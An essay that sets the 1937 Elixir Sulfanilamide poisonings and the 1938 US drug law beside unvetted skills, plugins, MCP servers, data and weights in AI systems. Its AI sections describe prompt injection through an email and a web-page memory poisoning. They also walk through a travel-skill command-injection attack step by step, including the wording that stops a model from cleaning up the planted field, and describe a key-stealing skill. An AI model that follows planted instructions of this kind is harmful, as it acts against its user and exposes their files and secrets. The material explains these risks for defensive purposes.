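# The 1937 Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths and unvetted tools, plugins and data in AI systems

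## What a medicine and an AI system are assembled from

Elixir Sulfanilamide was a raspberry-flavoured liquid medicine that the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, sold in September and October 1937. Its drug, sulfanilamide, was a good treatment for streptococcal infections, but it was dissolved in a liquid that was mostly diethylene glycol (DEG), a sweet industrial solvent that causes kidney failure. Ballentine (1981) recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, a history for the US Food and Drug Administration, that the company had not tested the mixture for toxicity, that US law did not require it to, and that more than 100 people died. People now build AI systems partly from tools, instructions, data and models that strangers have published. Whether one untested ingredient can make a useful AI system harmful in the same way depends first on how medicines and AI systems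 are assembled.

### The parts of a medicine

Most medicines contain a good deal besides the drug. US manufacturing rules (*§ 210.3 Definitions* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations) define a "component" as any ingredient used to make a medicine, even one absent from the finished product. The active ingredient is the component that treats the illness. Every other component is an inactive ingredient, which pharmacists usually call an excipient. The finished formulation is what the patient takes, such as a tablet, capsule or solution.

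According to Global Health NOW's *Elixir Sulfanilamide*, the elixir was 10% sulfanilamide and nearly all the rest was solvent (72% DEG and 16% water), so each spoonful contained about seven times as much DEG as drug. It also contained small amounts of raspberry extract for flavour, saccharin for sweetness, and amaranth (a red dye) and caramel for colour.

Excipients, the "inactive" ingredients in a medicine, make a drug easier to dissolve, keep it stable or make it bearable to swallow, according to *Learning Lessons from Adverse Drug Reactions in Children*, a review of drug harms. Manufacturers intend them to have no effect in the body, but they can have one. In one case from the same review, benzyl alcohol, an antibacterial excipient in ampoules of water and salt solution for injection, proved toxic to premature babies at a concentration of 0.9%. The babies were getting repeated injections,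 metabolised alcohol poorly, and received far more benzyl alcohol for their weight than a 70 kg adult would have. So a safety record with one group of patients does not carry over to another.

Unlike a tablet, a clear liquid medicine needs a solvent for its drug, and water barely dissolves sulfanilamide. At 25 °C, 100 ml of water dissolves about 0.8 g, according to measurements collected by Paruta and Piekos (1986), while the same volume of the elixir held about 10 g. A patient would have had to drink about 60 ml of a solution in plain water to get the half gram of drug in one 5 ml teaspoon of elixir. Water near boiling point dissolves far more, but the excess crystallises as the bottle cools.

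Diethylene glycol (DEG) dissolved the drug at full strength, but it was also poisonous, and checking whether the drug had dissolved could not have revealed that.

### How a tool reaches an AI system

In most current AI products, the counterpart of the active ingredient is a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text. The model can draft an email by itself, but to send one it needs a tool, which is a program it can call to read, analyse or change something outside itself. An AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools and acting on their results is called an agent.

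Tools for agents come in several kinds of package. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools to AI systems through the Model Context Protocol, a common connection standard. A plugin is an installable package that adds tools or instructions to an AI product. A skill is a similar package that consists mainly of written instructions telling an agent how to do a particular job, often with code attached. People download all of these from public catalogues called registries. A component of an AI system is anything made by an outside party that a developer or user has built in, including these packages, datasets and models.

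*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) counted 177,436 public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Their publishers range from AI companies and a bank to hobbyists. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found 48,682 skills from 17,130 authors on ClawHub, the largest public registry of skills, in March 2026. Of the skills, 44.3% contained executable code and the rest were plain-language instructions. The ClawHub figure includes many near-identical copies, and neither count measures how often people use the tools or skills.

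Stein's download figures are a rough measure of use. By that measure, tools that act on the world, for instance by editing files or sending money, rose from 27% of usage at the start of the period to 65% at the end. The comparison with medicines is loose here, because an excipient is supposed to have no effect on the patient, whereas most of the tools in use are meant to have effects. The share of new MCP servers with detectable AI help in the coding also rose, from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

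Li and colleagues describe a skill as a package that contains an instruction file called SKILL.md and may also include scripts, an installer and a list of dependencies. A dependency is a software library that another program needs to run, and each one is another component from another supplier. Some dependencies have a known vulnerability, which is a security flaw already listed in a public database, usually under a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number.

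A developer or an ordinary user picks the skill and installs it. The agent then handles most of the remaining steps, which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes in its documentation. At start-up the agent loads only the skill's name and a short description. When a request matches the description, the agent reads SKILL.md, which contains commands with blanks in them; a calculator skill would have a blank for the sum. The agent fills the blank with text from the user's request or from whatever else it is reading. The host program, the application in which the agent runs, then executes the command on the user's machine with the user's permissions, so in an ordinary set-up the script can open any file the user can. Whatever the script prints goes back into the agent's context, the text from which the model works out its next step.

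The model chooses a skill by its label, follows the written directions and runs a script whose code never enters its context.

MCP servers work in much the same way, except that the server may run on the supplier's computer. The first version of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), lets the model find and call tools by itself, but already says that a human should always be able to refuse a call. The later text, Model Context Protocol (2025), classes tools as "arbitrary code execution", meaning a tool can do anything a program can do, and requires the user's explicit consent before every call. But Model Context Protocol (2026), a post on the standard's official blog by engineers who work on it, reports that most client applications treat installation as the sign of trust and draw no finer distinctions. It adds that developers of autonomous agents regard confirmation prompts as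 friction.

### Data, documents and model weights

Training data and model weights are also components of an AI system, although no one installs them as programs. Developers often train models on datasets they collected or downloaded rather than wrote. Training uses the data to produce weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The data themselves are absent from the finished product, like some of the substances that drug law counts as components of a medicine. Many developers skip training and download finished weights from a registry, so their systems inherit the effects of whatever data the supplier used. A reviewer can read a script line by line, but weights run to billions of numbers, and a buyer learns how they behave mainly by running the model.

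Data poisoning means placing harmful examples in data that a model will learn from or consult. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) groups attacks embedded in training data or weights with those that stay inactive until a trigger appears, so the model may behave normally until then.

An agent also reads web pages, emails, company files and the output of other tools while it works. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of her inbox when one of the emails contains an instruction to forward all her files to a stranger. The user's request and the email's instruction end up in the same context, and the model cannot reliably distinguish which came from the user. This is called prompt injection, where an AI system reads content with hidden instructions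 and follows them as if they came from its user.

Documents can do damage without containing any instruction. In another of Qu and colleagues' examples, an agent gives a scientific paper a more favorable review than it deserves because the paper contains praise for its own work. Chu describes a delayed effect, in which a web page alters an agent's stored memory during a routine search and influences an unrelated task weeks later.

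### A travel booking, step by step

Suppose an employee asks her agent to book the trip described in an email, and the agent has a travel skill from a public registry. Li and colleagues use a simplified version of such a skill to explain how an attack works. They also found four near-identical copies of a real travel skill on ClawHub, with a flaw they class as unintentional. The following sequence combines the two examples.

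1. The author writes the skill and publishes it. In the real one, a script takes city names, dates and passenger details and pastes them unchecked into operating-system commands at nine places. The author could have tested what happens when the "city" is something else. The registry could have scanned the script before listing it.

2. The employee installs the skill. She or her employer could read every file first, as Anthropic advises for any skill from an unknown source, but that takes someone who can read code. Otherwise she has little to go on beyond the name and the description.

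3. The agent reads the email. An attacker wrote it, and in the destination field he has put a command substitution, a piece of text that a shell (the program that carries out typed commands) executes first and then replaces with the result. The host program could treat everything in the email as untrusted from this point on. The employee could spot the odd destination, if she opens the email herself.

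4. The agent copies the destination into the skill's command. Models sometimes tidy a strange city name into a normal one, which stops the attack by luck. Li and colleagues found that an explicit instruction in the content to pass the field on unchanged overrides the tidying. If the host program displays the full command and waits for approval, the employee can still refuse.

5. The host program runs the command. If it does so through a shell, the attacker's text executes before the skill has even started, and the quality of the skill makes no difference. The host's designers could have handed the destination over as plain text instead. In that case the outcome depends on the script, and a script that builds its own shell commands from the text can still set the attack off.

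6. The output returns to the agent's context. The real skill keeps login tokens and passengers' identity numbers on disk, so an attacker's command could collect both. The employer could have blocked connections to unknown addresses, and the host program could have removed secrets from the output.

In Li and colleagues' trials, the agent's shell executed the planted text before any of the travel skill's code ran. The commands in the skill's instructions also happen to bypass the faulty script. A component that people use every day can therefore contain a flaw that has no effect until someone calls the component in a slightly different way.

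The author, the registry, the employer, the employee and the host's designers each could have caught a problem, and each could assume that another had checked. In 1937, by contrast, a single company chose the solvent, mixed the elixir and shipped it.

### Three ways a component can be bad

A component chosen in good faith may still be untested. Massengill's chemist intended to use DEG as the elixir's solvent, and it would have passed an identity test, a laboratory check that a delivered ingredient is the substance named on its label. But the company had not tested whether DEG was safe to swallow. Drug law later addressed this problem by requiring approval before sale, which keeps a product off the market until a regulator has seen its test results and had the chance to refuse it. The travel skill is another example, since its author and its user both meant well.

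The intended use of a software component includes the other components it will run with. The Model Context Protocol engineers point out that a tool for searching email is neither safe nor dangerous alone. They borrow a rule of thumb from the programmer Simon Willison that data theft becomes possible once an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send messages out. Three tools from different suppliers can each provide one of these, and testing each tool separately would find nothing wrong.

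A component may also differ from its label. A drum can hold a different chemical from the one on its paperwork, and identity tests exist to catch that. Qu and colleagues describe a software equivalent, an image-generation skill with hidden code that copies the user's login key to a remote server. The standard's own labels offer little protection, because the supplier of an MCP server can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. A chemist can check a label by comparing the sample with a known substance, but a skill's label is harder to check because it describes behaviour, which a reviewer has to establish by reading the code or running it.

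A component may also change after someone has checked it. Anthropic warns that even a trustworthy skill can become unsafe when its external dependencies change. A skill that fetches a web page each time it runs may get a different page tomorrow. A supplier who runs an MCP server on its own computers can rewrite the tools without the user installing anything. A skill that names a dependency without specifying a version gets whichever version the installer selects at the time. Drug manufacturers manage variation by dividing production into batches of uniform quality, each with a number that can be traced to its complete history. The closest software equivalent is a bill of materials, which lists every component in a product with its version and supplier. It helps only if a component's version number changes whenever its contents do.

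## How an untested solvent reached patients in 1937

Massengill made its mistake in the summer of 1937, when it worked out how to make the elixir and which checks to run on it.

### A liquid form of a popular drug

*Effects of sulfanilamide* (Hillyer, 1940), a medical student's thesis, traces sulfanilamide to a dye chemist's work in 1908. In 1933 a German doctor reported that a red dye called Prontosil had worked remarkably well on a child with a blood infection. Gerhard Domagk then showed in mice that the dye fought streptococci, and French researchers found that its active part was sulfanilamide, which the body releases from the dye. According to the American Institute of the History of Pharmacy (AIHP), nobody held a patent on sulfanilamide, so any American company could sell it.

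Demand rose quickly after the drug cured President Roosevelt's son of a serious throat infection in late 1936. Companies including Merck, Squibb and Eli Lilly began making it. Appalachian History's *My chemists and I deeply regret the fatal results* (2019) gives American output in 1937 as about 350,000 pounds, nearly all of it for tablets, capsules, powder and injections.

In June a Massengill salesman reported that customers in the southern states wanted liquid sulfanilamide. Tablets were hard to swallow, and children balked at them. The Last Word on Nothing's *Watkins' Lethal Elixir* (2015) quotes a 1978 interview in which an FDA investigator said that a Southern doctor who could not give children and Black patients a red liquid medicine lost all standing as a doctor. A liquid would also set Massengill apart from larger companies. In November the trade journal *The Apothecary* wrote that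 there was no excuse for using diethylene glycol (DEG) except to gain a competitive advantage.

Harold Cole Watkins, the company's chief chemist, was responsible for making the liquid. He tried several solvents before settling on DEG, according to Munsey (2008), in *The bottle that contained a fatal remedy*, an article for bottle collectors that cites no document for the detail. DEG had been sold as an industrial solvent only since 1928, so there was no long record of its effects when swallowed.

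According to the manufacturing formula printed in Hillyer, the company made 80 gallons (about 300 litres) of elixir from 60 gallons of DEG and 58½ pounds of sulfanilamide, plus flavourings, a pound of saccharin, colouring and enough water to make up the volume. Three batches would make the 240 gallons the company produced. The recipe is 75% DEG and just under 9% sulfanilamide, close to the 72% and 10% chemists at the American Medical Association (AMA) later measured.

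Massengill's control laboratory then checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance and found them satisfactory, but did not test it on animals. An FDA agent in Bristol complained of "the total lack of testing facilities", while the local chamber of commerce protested that the company had well-equipped laboratories and six graduate pharmaceutical chemists. Both could be right, since a laboratory well equipped for chemistry may still be unable to test for toxicity.

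Outside bodies offered patients little protection. The AMA had a council that reviewed medicines, but submission was voluntary and Massengill had not submitted the elixir. AIHP reports that the FDA surveyed sulfanilamide manufacturers that summer and drafted a plan for regulating the drug, but too late to affect the elixir. Doctors' worries about sulfanilamide's toxicity had prompted the survey, so attention was on the active ingredient.

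The company began shipping on 4 September. It sent out 633 commercial shipments and 671 samples for doctors, according to *Elixir sulfanilamide scandal* (Buratovich, 2022).

### How much DEG the label prescribed

The bottles were reddish brown with a yellow label. TIME's *Medicine* column printed the label's text on 1 November 1937. Patients were to take two or three teaspoonfuls in water every four hours, reduce the dose to one or two after 24 hours, and continue until recovery. The label listed no ingredient except sulfanilamide and gave no smaller dose for children.

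A 5 ml teaspoon of the elixir contained 3.6 ml of DEG, or about 4 g. A patient who took every dose, including those at night, would swallow 12 to 18 teaspoonfuls on the first day, containing 48 to 73 g of DEG, and then 24 to 48 g of DEG on each later day.

The toxicological review *Diethylene glycol* gives human doses from the 1937 cases, drawing on a 1939 study by Calvery and Klumpp. The smallest fatal total dose was about 1.1 g per kilogram of body weight, or 77 g for a 70 kg adult. An adult taking the higher dose on the label would pass that amount with the first dose of the second day, and one taking the lower dose would pass it during the third day. Outcomes varied a good deal among adults, who took from 16 g to 190 g in total. Those who survived had taken 60 g on average.

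Children reached a lethal dose much sooner. A four-year-old boy in Florida died after taking two ounces, according to US Deadly Events' *1937 — Sep-Oct, Elixir Sulfanilamide poisoning due to addition of diethylene glycol*, a list of victims compiled from newspapers and local research. Two ounces contain about 48 g of DEG, which is nearly three times the smallest lethal dose if he weighed 16 kg.

The instruction to continue until recovery added to the danger, because it gave patients a reason to keep taking the elixir as the solvent made them sicker.

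### What DEG does to the body

DEG does most of its harm after the body has altered it. The gut absorbs it quickly, and alcohol dehydrogenase, the enzyme that also breaks down ordinary alcohol, begins turning it into 2-hydroxyethoxyacetic acid. This acid kills the cells lining the fine tubes in the kidney where urine forms. When researchers blocked the enzyme in rats, the animals excreted almost only unchanged DEG, and the same dose was less poisonous. Some older experiments pointed instead to oxalic acid, which forms crystals in the kidneys, but ethylene glycol, a related chemical present as an impurity, may explain at least part of that result.

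In rats, the amount of diethylene glycol (DEG) in the blood halves in about three and a half hours, and most of it leaves in the urine. If people clear DEG at a similar rate, a patient taking the elixir every four hours still had part of the last dose in the blood when taking the next. Once the kidneys failed, the body lost its main means of removing DEG.

Patients first had headaches, dizziness, nausea and vomiting. They passed less and less urine and then none, and had severe pain in the abdomen and back. Many went into a stupor and had convulsions before they died. Ballentine says the illness lasted 7 to 21 days, while Buratovich says death followed in two to seven days, probably because they count from different points. Doctors in 1937 had no antidote or treatment. A 1973 case report describes an alcoholic who took 150 to 200 ml of DEG, roughly the amount in three days of the elixir at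 the higher label dose, and survived because of dialysis.

### The telegram from Tulsa

The earliest death in the US Deadly Events list is that of a 22-year-old man in Clayton, Alabama, on 24 September. Others followed within days in Alabama, Mississippi and Georgia. The patients were scattered and already had infections. By the dates in the list, about 40 people had died before the AMA learned that anything was wrong.

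The warning came from Tulsa, Oklahoma, where most of the victims were children and four victims died at one hospital in six days. James Stephenson, president of the county medical society, had heard that six patients had died of kidney failure after taking the elixir. On 11 October he telegraphed the AMA to ask what the medicine contained, because the label did not list its ingredients. The AMA replied that it did not know the product and had never approved a liquid form of sulfanilamide.

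The AMA then telegraphed the company's owner, Samuel Evans Massengill. He supplied the composition but asked the AMA to keep it strictly confidential, and suggested that patients had fallen ill from mixing the elixir with other drugs. He and Watkins admitted (reluctantly, according to Appalachian History) that they had done no toxicity tests. Watkins swallowed small amounts of DEG and of the elixir to show his confidence in them and felt no ill effects. This proved little, because a healthy adult would need about 19 teaspoonfuls to reach the smallest known fatal dose.

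The AMA's chemists had identified DEG in the elixir by 12 October, according to Buratovich. In Ballentine's history, the AMA isolated the poison and warned the public at once, but a United Press report of 18 October shows that the AMA was still considering whether the cause was a manufacturing error, a breakdown of the sulfanilamide in the presence of another ingredient, or a direct effect of one of the other ingredients. Chemical analysis had shown what the elixir contained, but to find out which ingredient was killing people, someone had to feed the ingredients to animals separately.

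### Separating the solvent from the drug

According to *Keeping watch* in University of Chicago Magazine, the FDA lacked the means to do this itself and asked Eugene Geiling's laboratory at the University of Chicago for help. Frances Kelsey, then a graduate student, helped with the animal work. *Prescription Elixir Causes More than One Hundred Deaths* (Trevino, 2022) credits her alone with isolating the cause, leaving out the AMA's chemists and the rest of Geiling's group.

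*The Elixir Sulfanilamide-Massengill* (1937), an editorial in the Canadian Medical Association Journal, summarises the studies that the AMA published on 6 November. The researchers tested four preparations on rats, rabbits and dogs: pure DEG, pure sulfanilamide, Massengill's elixir, and a copy of the elixir made by the AMA's chemists from pure ingredients. Testing DEG and sulfanilamide separately allowed them to distinguish the solvent's effects from the drug's. They included the copy to check for a bad batch, since a contaminant or factory error would have made only the original poisonous. They concluded that DEG had caused the deaths and that sulfanilamide had played no appreciable part.

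Geiling, Coon and Schoeffel gave DEG to small groups of animals by stomach tube every day. Rats showed no effect at 1.68 g per kilogram a day. At 7.56 g and above, they became thirsty and passed large amounts of urine, then went into kidney failure and coma and died within two to five days. Rabbits died of kidney failure at 1.68 g, the same dose that had shown no effect in rats. The researchers used only one or two rabbits at each dose, but the patients had also died of kidney failure.

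Poe and Witt, two chemists at the University of Colorado, soon repeated part of the work. For *Toxicity of Sulfanilamide and Diethylene Glycol*, they made their own copy of the elixir, fed it to young white rats and got results very close to Geiling's. Heating the copy to 95 °C for half an hour did not change its toxicity, which counts against the idea that heat during manufacture had created a new poison. Gram for gram, sulfanilamide was more poisonous to the rats than DEG, with a toxic dose of 2.6 g per kilogram compared with about 12.5 g for the solvent. But the elixir contained several times as much solvent as drug, and people turned out to tolerate DEG much less well than rats do.

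In a fuller report in 1938, Geiling and Cannon ruled out contaminants such as mercury, which can produce similar symptoms. They thought the makers had not known the product might be toxic.

### What Watkins could have known

Ballentine writes that "a few simple tests on experimental animals" would have exposed the danger, and that even a review of the medical journals would have found evidence of kidney damage. Buratovich adds that the FDA had advised against using glycols, the chemical family that includes DEG, in food. Watkins did not know of this advice, and according to Trevino, he had not read the current literature on DEG either.

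Little had been published about DEG's toxicity. Poe and Witt cite two earlier papers as finding it toxic to small animals: Hanzlik, Seidenfeld and Johnson (1931) and Haag and Ambrose (1937). Von Oettingen and Jirouch had also published a study of ethylene glycol and its derivatives in 1931. Haag and Ambrose's experiment most closely resembles the elixir's use, because their animals took DEG daily. They gave it to rats in drinking water for up to 100 days, with five rats at each of six concentrations.

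The table compares their results and Geiling's with the label dose for a 70 kg adult. All doses are in grams of DEG per kilogram of body weight per day.

| Who took it | Daily dose | How long | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult following the label, first day | 0.7 to 1.0 | 1 day | |
| Adult following the label, later days | 0.35 to 0.7 | until recovery | |
| Rats, Haag and Ambrose | up to 0.27 | 100 days | no damage found |
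| Rats, Haag and Ambrose | 1.04 | 100 days | pigment deposits in the spleen |
| Rats, Haag and Ambrose | 6.27 and above | 8 to 9 days | all died |
| Rats, Geiling and colleagues | 1.68 | up to 8 days | no effect |
| Rats, Geiling and colleagues | 7.56 and above | 2 to 5 days | kidney failure and death |
| Rabbits, Geiling and colleagues | 1.68 and 3.36 | up to 9 days | deaths from kidney failure |

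A chemist who looked up Haag and Ambrose's rat study in the summer of 1937 could have found only limited reassurance in it. Rats lived for 100 days on about the amount that the label would prescribe for an adult's first day, with nothing worse than deposits in the spleen. Every rat on six times that amount died in little more than a week, and the experiment tested no dose in between. That left a thin safety margin for a medicine meant for sick people, especially for a small child taking an adult's dose.

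So Watkins could have known that DEG killed animals and that nobody had shown it to be safe for people at anything like the dose he planned. That was reason enough to test it or look for another solvent. He could hardly have known how little it takes to kill a person, because the figure of 1.1 g per kilogram comes from patients who took his company's elixir. The single dose that kills half of a group of animals is 10 to 27 g per kilogram for rats, mice and dogs, and nearly 5 g per kilogram for rabbits. The toxicological review offers two possible reasons why the dose was lower in people and does not choose between them. Sulfanilamide may have been more available inside cells when DEG was present, or people may be more sensitive to DEG than rodents are, as they are to ethylene glycol.

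Ballentine's remark about a few simple tests therefore needs some qualification. The elixir might well have passed a week-long test on rats at one and a half times the heaviest label dose. A test on rabbits would probably have stopped it, and so would a test on rats at the much higher doses that Geiling's group tried within weeks of the first reports, but Massengill ran none of these tests.

### Counting the dead

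The reported number of deaths depends on when the source was written and how it counts doubtful cases. TIME reported at least 41 on 1 November, and the Canadian editorial reported 71 by 6 November. The official report to Congress late that year counted 73 people who died as a direct result of taking the elixir, and another 20 who died after taking it, but possibly not from the elixir alone.

Many of the patients were already dangerously ill, which made it hard to determine whether the elixir had caused some of the deaths. Susie Mae DeLoach, a 16-year-old in South Carolina, cut her leg on barbed wire in late September, and the infection had reached her heart by the time a second doctor prescribed the elixir. Her kidneys then failed and she died. Some doctors also hid deaths from inspectors.

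Most later histories, including Wax (1995), *Elixirs, Diluents, and the Passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, give 105 deaths. Since 73 and 20 make only 93, the higher figure must include at least 12 deaths that the official report did not, as well as doubtful cases that it listed separately. The US Deadly Events list gives totals from 98 to 115, depending on how one adds up state and local reports. Some of its entries are marked "possible" or "probable", and several patients from East St. Louis, Illinois, died in hospitals across the river in Missouri, so it would be easy to count someone twice. "About 105" is a fair summary, and 73 is the number investigators were sure of in 1937.

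The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* divides the 105 deaths into 71 adults and 34 children. The toxicological review lists 71 adults and 41 children, which would total 112, so the 41 looks like an error. The review also cites Calvery and Klumpp's count of 248 survivors, 48 of them children. On these figures, 353 people are known to have taken the elixir and 30% of them died. The death rate was 41% among children and 26% among adults, as one would expect if many children took doses close to an adult's. The true rates were probably somewhat lower, because people who took a spoonful or two and felt fine had little reason to come forward.

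The death rate could differ widely from one doctor's patients to another's. Archie Calhoun of Mount Olive, Mississippi, prescribed the elixir to 13 people, and six died, including his best friend. The victims together drank about six gallons, by Ballentine's figures, of the 240 the company made.

### Massengill's denial and Watkins's death

On 23 October Samuel Massengill told the Associated Press in a statement that he regretted the deaths, but that the company had made no error in manufacture and could not have foreseen the results. "I do not feel that there was any responsibility on our part," he said. The factory had followed its formula. Massengill blamed the active ingredient, saying that sulfanilamide had been approved and widely used in other forms and that "now its many bad effects are developing." Two weeks later the AMA published the animal studies that cleared sulfanilamide.

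They did not change the company's position. In a press statement that December, now in AIHP's archive, Massengill cited an unnamed "body of scientists" who thought no chemist or pharmacologist was likely ever to work out exactly what had happened. He also objected that DEG was not used in antifreeze and that TIME must have been thinking of ethylene glycol. TIME had called DEG "a close relative" of the alcohol used in car radiators, which is correct. TIME's *Medicine* column reported that month that the local medical society had passed a vote of confidence in the company's integrity and declared its "continued complete confidence in his products".

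Accounts of Watkins's death differ. Ballentine writes that he committed suicide after learning of the elixir's effects, which suggests he died in the autumn of 1937. Buratovich also calls it suicide but dates it to 17 January 1939, some 15 months after the first reports and three months after the court case over the elixir's label ended. Trevino writes that the company had fired Watkins and that he shot himself while cleaning his gun, though she adds that many people believe he meant to do it.

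## The 1938 drug law and what it required

In October 1937 no US law prohibited companies from selling poisonous medicines, though Ballentine notes that doing so was bad for business. The national law on medicines dated from 1906 and dealt with purity and honest labels.

### What the 1906 Act covered

The Pure Food and Drugs Act (U.S. Congress, 1906) banned interstate trade in adulterated or misbranded food and drugs. To avoid being adulterated, a drug listed in one of the two official reference books had to match the book's standard or state its own standard on the label. Any other drug only had to match the strength and purity its seller claimed. A drug was misbranded if its label was false or misleading, if it was sold under another product's name, or if the label omitted the amount of certain listed substances, such as alcohol, morphine, cocaine and heroin. Diethylene glycol (DEG) was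 not on the list.

The same Act protected food better, treating it as adulterated if it contained an added poison that might make it harmful. If Massengill had sold its mixture as a raspberry drink, the DEG alone would have made the sale a crime. Cavers, a law professor who had helped draft the first of the later bills, explains in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* why the food rule would not have worked for medicines. Many useful drugs are poisonous in large amounts, so a ban on poisonous ingredients would have taken them off the market too. The test in the later bills was instead whether a medicine was dangerous when patients used it as the label directed.

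In 1912 Congress had amended the law to ban false claims of cures, but the government had to prove that the seller meant to swindle people. The maker of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed sold for diabetes, was acquitted. The amendment was no use against the elixir anyway, because sulfanilamide did cure infections.

The FDA's only legal basis for action was the product's name. Pharmacists used "elixir" to mean a solution in alcohol, and Massengill's contained none, so the label was false. The FDA made 25 seizures on that ground. Ballentine writes that if the company had called its product a "solution", the FDA would have had no charge to bring and no authority to recover the bottles. Walter Campbell, the head of the agency, complained at the time that it had to proceed on "a technical and trivial charge of misbranding".

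### What the company paid

Samuel Massengill pleaded guilty, and accounts of his fine differ because there were two cases. TIME reported $16,800 in October 1938, which matches the official notice of the first case, the National Library of Medicine's *Adulteration and misbranding of Elixir Sulfanilamide*. The library's second notice of the same title records another guilty plea and a further $9,300. The total is $26,100, which Junod (2018), in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug*, rounds to $26,000 and calls the largest fine ever imposed under the 1906 Act. Buratovich gives the number of counts as 174, so the fines would average exactly $150 per count, below the Act's $200 maximum for a first offence.

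Both notices list adulteration as well as misbranding, although the usual account is that the name was the only offence. In the first case, the judge struck out some of the counts after the company argued that they did not amount to a crime. For a medicine outside the reference books, adulteration could only mean that its strength or purity fell short of what the seller claimed, and neither charge made it an offence to sell a medicine because it was poisonous.

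Relatives of the dead had collected over $150,000 in civil claims from Massengill by October 1938, according to TIME. Buratovich puts the eventual payments at more than half a million dollars, about twenty times the fine. The company therefore had a strong financial reason to test the elixir before selling it, but had not done so.

The elixir had also bypassed the American Medical Association's (AMA) voluntary review, and Geiling notes that the FDA did not know its composition. AIHP's *Sulfanilamide and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* describes professional endorsement in those years as mostly a formality, though it says the endorsements came from the American Pharmaceutical Association. A cautious doctor could have prescribed only drugs the AMA had accepted, but Massengill could ship the elixir without anyone's approval.

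### The reform bill before the deaths

The effort to replace the 1906 Act began in early 1933, when Campbell went to see Rexford Tugwell, the new Assistant Secretary of Agriculture, about residues of the insecticide lead arsenate on fruit. He also raised the law's other failings. According to FDA Consumer's *1938--The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1981), Tugwell had President Roosevelt's permission for a new law by that afternoon. Royal Copeland, a senator from New York and a physician, introduced the bill on 12 June and later admitted that he had not read all of it.

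The bill covered food, cosmetics and advertising as well as drugs, so several industries opposed it. Drug companies warned that Americans would lose the right to treat themselves. Publishers feared losing advertising revenue, and by Cavers's count the *New York Times* put the bill on its front page once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. The AMA sent nobody to the first hearings but submitted a brief objecting to the powers the Secretary of Agriculture would get.

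The FDA responded with an exhibit of products it could not act against under the old law. A reporter named the exhibit the "American Chamber of Horrors". *Part II* of the agency's official history mentions an eyelash dye that blinded at least one woman and a radium tonic that slowly killed its users.

The Senate passed the bill in 1935, but only after Josiah Bailey of North Carolina won an amendment limiting the FDA to a single seizure of a misbranded product unless the agency first showed that the product was imminently dangerous to health. The elixir would have met that test, but making the case would have taken time while bottles were still in people's homes. In 1936 the House passed its own version, which left advertising to the Federal Trade Commission. The House then rejected Copeland's compromise by 190 votes to 70. The Senate passed a new bill in March 1937, but the House had not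 acted on it when the first patients died that September.

In November 1937, TIME wrote that the proposed drug bill would have made Massengill liable to federal prosecution. Cavers thought the disaster could well have happened under any of the earlier bills. Both are probably right, because those bills would have let the FDA seize a dangerous medicine but would not have required anyone to show the agency the tests before selling it. Cavers thought a workable licensing system would have protected people much better, but the drafters' task in 1933 was to revise the law within its existing framework, in which the FDA mostly acted after a violation. In 1938, he judged that anything more ambitious would have failed politically, and he doubted that the science was ready for a comprehensive system.

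### What the deaths added

That winter Copeland and Virgil Chapman, a congressman from Kentucky, each introduced a bill on new drugs. Copeland's would have kept a new drug off the market until the Secretary of Agriculture issued a finding that it was "not unsafe for use". Chapman's let a new drug go on sale after a waiting period unless the Secretary objected. Congress put Chapman's version into the main bill, where it became section 505.

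The table shows how three measures apply to the elixir: the law in force in 1937, Copeland's 1935 bill as he first introduced it, and the law Congress finally passed.

| | 1906 Act | 1935 bill | 1938 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company must submit safety tests before sale | no | no | yes |
| FDA can seize the elixir because it is dangerous | no | yes | yes |
| Label must list the solvent | no | yes | no |

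The last row is surprising because the 1935 bill originally required the full formula on the label. Drug companies objected that this would destroy their property rights, and by 1938 the requirement had shrunk to the active ingredients and 19 other named drugs. DEG was neither, so the label did not have to list it. A prosecutor might still have argued that a label was misleading if it hid a fact that mattered to the patient's safety. But a doctor in Tulsa reading a label written under the new rules could have known as little about the bottle's contents as James Stephenson did when he telegraphed the AMA.

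The deaths caused the new-drug section of the 1938 law. Cavers calls them "directly responsible" for it. Earlier deaths from other drugs had not led to such a provision. Campbell pointed out in 1937 that dinitrophenol, a slimming drug, had been killing and blinding people for years.

The deaths' effect on the rest of the law is harder to judge. The FDA's history credits the public outcry with propelling the bill through Congress, and Junod wonders whether it could have passed without public support. Cavers, writing five months after the law passed, said there had seldom been reason to doubt that Congress would enact something. He also suspected that few Americans knew it had. He calls himself a biased judge, but he was close to events, and the last months of debate fit his account better than the FDA's. Congress spent those months debating advertising and apples. The bill could still have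 failed more than six months after the deaths, because apple growers, who disliked limits on insecticide residues, had won a clause that would have let any one of more than eighty district courts block a food or drug regulation nationwide. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Agriculture, wrote that he would rather keep the 1906 Act than accept the clause.

Junod found a story from those weeks in the papers of Ruth Lamb, the FDA's education officer, but does not vouch for it. A rumour went round that Shirley Temple might play a child poisoned by the elixir in a film, and Lamb hinted that someone had started the rumour to put pressure on the bill's last opponents.

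Negotiators softened the apple growers' clause, and Roosevelt signed the Act on 25 June 1938. The House had not acted on the bill in 1937 but passed it the following June. The deaths are one obvious reason for the change. Another is that Congress had by then given the Federal Trade Commission control of drug advertising in a separate law, which removed the dispute that had defeated the bill in 1936. The deaths probably led Congress to pass the Act sooner, but nobody can say how much sooner.

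### Section 505, step by step

The U.S. *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) classed a drug as new if experts did not generally recognise its composition as safe for the use described on the label. A drug was also new if tests had convinced experts it was safe but patients had not yet used it much or for long. Older medicines were exempt as long as their labels gave the same conditions of use as before.

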